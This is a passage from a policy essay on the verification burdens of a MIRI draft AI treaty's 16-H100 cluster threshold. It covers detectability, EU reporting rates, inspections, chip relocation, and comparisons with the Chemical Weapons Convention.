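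Chip counts suggest a lower figure. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners outside China. Guessing that a tenth of those 3.36 million chips are in clusters averaging 40 chips gives 8,400 such clusters, and guessing a hundredth gives 840.

### Who owns 16 to 100 chips

Universities are the best documented of the small owners. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 computing clusters at German academic institutions, including clusters at 55 of the 64 universities. Fifteen of the clusters consist mainly of GPUs, and others may contain some. The study sorts the rest by number of ordinary processor cores, so it is unclear how many would exceed 16 H100s. Even so, German officials would have dozens of academic sites to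 check.

American departments often have less hardware, but the MIRI draft might cover them anyway. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, describes researchers who try out new methods on a workstation with one GPU and then move to a handful of shared servers, each with eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so three of these servers are about as fast as eight H100s, which is half the draft's speed limit. However, the larger version of the A100 has as much memory as an H100. Three servers with that version have 1,920 gigabytes, above the draft's limit of 1,280, so a department could have to declare them.

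The number of GPUs each researcher can use understates the size of academic clusters. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Those GPUs may belong to a much larger shared cluster, and the draft agreement's threshold applies to the whole cluster.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and governments and universities about 15%. A threshold of 10,000 chips would therefore mainly cover firms with lawyers and compliance staff. Lowering it to 16 would add places where a professor or a single system administrator has to do the paperwork. No count of hospitals or small companies with clusters of this size seems to exist.

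### What outsiders can see

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable by outsiders, chiefly by satellite, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

| H100s | Power draw | Typical cooling equipment | Where else the same equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
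| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

Cooling is the main clue for identifying a site. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but must shed 10 megawatts of heat. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall cooling towers beside a small building therefore looks unusual from above. A site with 1,000 chips doesn't need cooling towers.

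In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, including a university cluster. Four sites are too few to show the exact size below which the method fails.

Electricity use is a weaker clue. AI chips often run day and night, so their demand is unusually steady, but so is that of smelters, paper mills and cold stores. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of them far larger than 10 megawatts. A 100-kilowatt cluster looks like any of millions of mid-size commercial customers. Two eight-chip H100 servers, which together exactly meet MIRI's threshold, draw only about 20 kilowatts.

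*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, so someone would still have to go inside to check, even when a data centre is easy to see.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and combining several methods would help. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

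It is easier to find out who bought chips than where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, but identified the sites of only 15%, partly because it looked only for large sites. Enforcing an agreement on clusters of 16 to 10,000 chips would therefore depend mostly on records and on people who know about the clusters.

### Compulsory reporting in the European Union

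The European Union already has a compulsory register of medium-sized sites. According to the European Commission, data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts (roughly that of 500 H100s) have had to report on their energy use and related matters since 2023.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) estimates that 2,199 data centres should have reported in the first round, and counts 770 that did, or 35%. The rate was 73% in Germany and 15% in Ireland, and six countries supplied no usable data. The true rate is probably lower than 35%, because the 770 include some sites below the reporting threshold. The estimated total is also uncertain, since it relies partly on a directory that data centres join voluntarily.

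According to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), 104 Dutch data centres reported in the second year, up from 80, while estimates of the total ranged from 184 to 289. More than a quarter of those that reported left out their energy use, and these centres accounted for almost half of the reported floor space.

The low response is a poor guide to how owners would behave under a treaty on superintelligence. The European rule is about energy efficiency, and the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* reports no known penalty for ignoring it. More owners should report under a treaty enforced by fines and police. But the low response shows how hard it would be to use a new register to find cheats. On these figures, an inspector looking for one hidden cluster in the EU would start with more than 1,400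 missing reports, nearly all of them due from owners with nothing to hide.

### What owners and their staff would have to do

Appendix D of the MIRI draft rates the tools a government could use to find clusters on its own territory. Satellites and electricity records are no help at 100 chips or fewer, and police methods become more important:

| Tool | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
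| Compulsory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
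| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat | – | – | – |
| Payments for handing over chips | – | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sting operations | – | – | Very useful | Very useful |

Reporting gets the top rating at every size, which seems optimistic given the European experience. Under Article V, the authority must also receive 14 days' notice of any transfer of chips, even within one country, and approve it first. To lend one of its servers to another campus, the university with 40 H100s would have to tell its government at least two weeks ahead, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, and the university couldn't sell the parts without permission.

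If reporting for each of 8,400 small clusters took the 333 hours a year that American officials' 2024 estimate implied, the total would be 2.8 million hours, or about 1,500 full-time jobs. Small owners would have less to report but also less help with reporting.

Sellers would do most of the work of tracing chips through sales records. Chipmakers and server companies such as Dell and Lenovo would hand over several years of records showing who bought what, and inspectors from other countries could check samples instead of every company's full customer list. Baker and colleagues would also use documents from suppliers of other specialised data-centre parts, but a cluster of two or three servers may not need those parts. Smuggled chips would also be missing from the records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, enough for at least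 6,250 clusters of 16.

Interviewers would question AI researchers, data-centre operators, hardware dealers and the technicians who install cooling. A large site involves many such people, but a small cluster might involve just one researcher and a delivery driver, which is probably why interviews get a lower rating at 16 chips.

Article X protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including contractors, suppliers and relatives who help. Countries would have to prevent reprisals, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements against them. The draft offers no reward. Its drafters considered one but worried that people would see it as paying citizens to betray their country.

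As a last resort, Article X allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites if there is credible evidence. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. But no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year, and the United States and China must both agree to each one, so either could block an inspection in its own territory. Twenty inspections a year might be enough to deter a large secret project, but they could not cover thousands of possible small ones. Each country's own police would have to search for small clusters, and they could also pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips.

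This works if the owner is a private citizen whom the government wants to catch, but works badly if the government itself is cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

### A deadline for each cluster size

Article V gives every owner above the threshold 120 days to comply, but Appendix D sets out a slower timetable for finding and monitoring clusters. Those above 10,000 H100s would come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Governments would then have until the second year to find the rest.

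These deadlines are close to the time each size of cluster needs to complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP. The drafters put this at 1.2 days for 10,000 chips, 12 days for 1,000, 117 days for 100 and two years for 16. The smallest cluster in each band would therefore come under monitoring at about the time it could first break the ban.

Clusters near the top of a band would have much more time than they need to complete a banned run. One with 99 H100s falls in the last group and could complete six such runs in two years. An extra deadline for clusters above 50 chips, perhaps after eight months, would remove much of this excess time. It would also require finding those clusters sooner, and the later deadline is meant to allow time for finding them.

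### Moving small clusters

Under the MIRI draft, large sites could mostly stay where they are. A company would keep its building and chips and could go on running existing AI models for customers, but it would have to accept continuous monitoring. This could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors that measure power use. Inspectors might also rerun some of the company's computations to check that it had described them honestly. If they couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch the chips off.

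Owners of fewer than 1,000 H100s would probably have to move their chips. Appendix D calls for gathering these clusters into a manageable number of secure facilities, where the owners could still use them over the internet. Governments could also buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them. The US government could take the chips by eminent domain if it paid fair compensation. Owners might not be allowed to sell one chip to get back under the threshold, because the draft forbids splitting up a cluster to escape the rules.

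The main reason to move chips into larger facilities is that they would need fewer inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using about 1,400 cameras. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. At two inspectors per site, 8,400 small clusters would need 16,800 inspectors. If the same 336,000 chips were in facilities of 10,000 each, 34 facilities would need 68 inspectors. Even if each of these facilities needed ten times as many inspectors as a power plant, the total would be 680.

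Scher and colleagues don't consider the move overly onerous, because many people already rent computing power remotely. That is fair for a company that mostly runs standard software, but less convincing for some researchers. One participant in the workshop behind *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* had built her own servers because storing large datasets in the cloud cost too much. Her group also found shared campus machines hard to use, because researchers couldn't change the system software and large jobs waited so long that some never ran. Hospitals would also have to send patient records to a building where foreign inspectors work.

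Owners who moved their chips would at least keep the right to use them. If the government bought the chips instead, researchers would depend on officials to allocate time on them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at leading American research universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, so smaller institutions might reasonably fear getting less than their share.

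### Single chips and gaming computers

Someone could build a cluster above the threshold by buying chips one at a time. According to the notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, governments should therefore make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Read literally, this excludes the sale of a single H100. The drafters considered requiring sellers to register all such chips but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have listed every cluster.

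Gaming cards are slower, but three or four RTX 4090s would match one H100. Nvidia also sells desktop processors for AI work that are often at least a third as fast as its data-centre chips. One of the drafters expects these to count as AI chips. People could still own one or two without registering, though the seller might have to keep a record.

At 16 chips, the draft would hardly affect private life, but better algorithms could lead to a threshold low enough to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues call monitoring those "certainly not morally desirable", yet the articles that let the authority change the threshold set no minimum, so a later council could decide to include them.

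Negotiators could write a minimum threshold into the agreement, for example four H100-equivalents, or about a dozen gaming cards. This would reassure the public with little downside in the early years. If algorithms improved so much that a dozen gaming cards became dangerous, governments would have to amend the agreement. A decision to monitor people's homes should probably require an amendment anyway.

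The research restrictions could affect consumers first. The draft's notes suggest that its limits on chip research might one day cover consumer hardware that is good at training AI. Graphics cards might then improve more slowly, even for people who only use them to play games.

### Abuse by governments

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse a system that gathers AI hardware in a few places, monitors its use and tracks researchers. They respond mainly that having no agreement would be worse. In that case, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies. If the company could control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts some research. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow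 legal powers, transparency and controls shared among several countries.

This answer is a reason to prefer the agreement to no agreement, and it will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon and believe the agreement would prevent it. It doesn't help much in choosing a threshold. A threshold of 1,000 chips would put almost the same controls on the largest companies and leave most universities and small firms alone. A threshold of 16 chips is justified only if the extra protection outweighs the burden of official scrutiny on perhaps thousands more owners.

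Some of the safeguards would also be weaker in authoritarian countries. Under Article IX, a researcher's own government could supervise interviews by American and Chinese officials to prevent misconduct. A researcher who knew about a secret state project might say very little in front of their own government's officials. The draft's dispute procedure is for governments, so an owner whose chips the police had wrongly seized would have to rely on domestic courts.

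### Trade secrets and scientific work

Data-centre companies already resist much milder disclosure requirements. EU law required them to publish their energy figures unless this would reveal trade secrets. According to the Green Web Foundation, the companies consider the figures trade secrets, which allows them to report the figures to the authorities without publishing them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* confirms that confidentiality has been one of the main difficulties with the scheme.

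The MIRI draft's protections bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site and require the authority to keep a log of access to training data. Under the draft, sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies, could also have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners.

However, Article X also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A French company's chip register would go to both governments, along with any inspection results. The two powers may insist on this because neither would trust a summary. This is a real disadvantage for everyone else, and the confidentiality rules do little to reduce it.

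The cluster threshold applies to hardware regardless of its use, so it can affect scientists even though the drafters tell them that research on specific applications would stay legal. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) finds that the GPU clusters of Australian research institutions serve chemistry and astronomy as well as AI. An astronomer who shares a cluster with AI researchers would have to work on monitored machines, which might be moved to another city.

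As a possible compromise, Article VII lets the authority restrict the numerical precision of chips to separate AI from other work. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. If engineers could reliably lock a cluster to 64-bit work, it would be slow at training AI and might need few inspections. The article also allows limits on the speed of links between chips, which would be much worse for scientists because large simulations often run on many chips at once.

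### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 faced a similar problem, since thousands of ordinary factories handle chemicals that could be used in weapons. Scher and colleagues took their challenge inspections from the convention. They could also have borrowed its separate thresholds for when a site must be declared and when it must accept inspections.

The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with little peaceful use. Even so, a laboratory may make up to 100 grams of them a year for medical or research purposes without declaring it. For the other two schedules, the convention's Verification Annex sets these yearly amounts for each plant:

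| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, with some commercial uses | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, which industry makes in large quantities | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Inspections therefore start at roughly seven to ten times the amount that triggers a declaration. MIRI's draft sets both thresholds at 16 H100s. A two-tier version might require owners to declare clusters above 16 H100s and accept continuous monitoring above 160. Owners in between would keep their chips in place and face occasional random visits. Most universities would then not have to move their chips, but 160 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 73 days under the drafters' assumptions. Inspectors would have to visit every month or two, or they would need records that the owner couldn't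 alter. If the upper threshold were 50 chips, the same run would take almost eight months, and two or three visits a year might be enough.

The convention also protects secrets through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to rooms that the inspectors choose at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to address their concerns in some other way. Inspectors may still be able to take a chemical sample near a covered reactor vessel. But inspectors at an AI site would need to check what the computers are running, which they can't do if the computers are logged off. Managed access would therefore need a technical substitute, such as a trusted device that checks the computations without revealing them.

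The MIRI draft makes challenge inspections easier to block than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It requires every council member to agree to an inspection, whereas the convention lets one go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. The convention's rule would be hard to transfer to a council of two, and even a strong rule may go unused, as no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

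### Could the chips replace the inspectors?

Much of the intrusion comes from inspecting machines in person. If chips could provide reliable proof of their location and use, a university could keep its cluster on campus and inspectors would rarely need to visit. The MIRI agreement favors this approach and expects remote monitoring of chips to be possible once the technology is mature.

Ansari's ratings in April 2026 showed that the technology for enforcing a low threshold wasn't mature. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that researchers had proposed ways to control declared chips but had not finalised them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current chips probably aren't secure enough to stop an owner from tampering with location checks.

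Scher and colleagues' November 2025 timetable for secure controls implies that small clusters could start returning to their owners between late 2028 and late 2032. If an agreement came into force in 2027, those clusters would need to be housed elsewhere until then.

A less secure system might be enough for small private owners. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that workable but weaker controls could be ready within months. They think location tracking through software updates would be most effective against people without government backing. Officials could bundle the tracking with essential security updates to encourage owners to install it. A university that agreed to the tracking could keep its 40 H100s, so the authority could send its inspectors to larger sites instead.

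Article VII would let the United States and China disable chips remotely if they couldn't verify compliance. A hospital would avoid inspections of its server room, but at least one foreign government would be able to shut down its computers. If the remote controls were weak, a government could also order its own universities to disable them, and a few dozen university clusters working together would be enough for a serious secret project.
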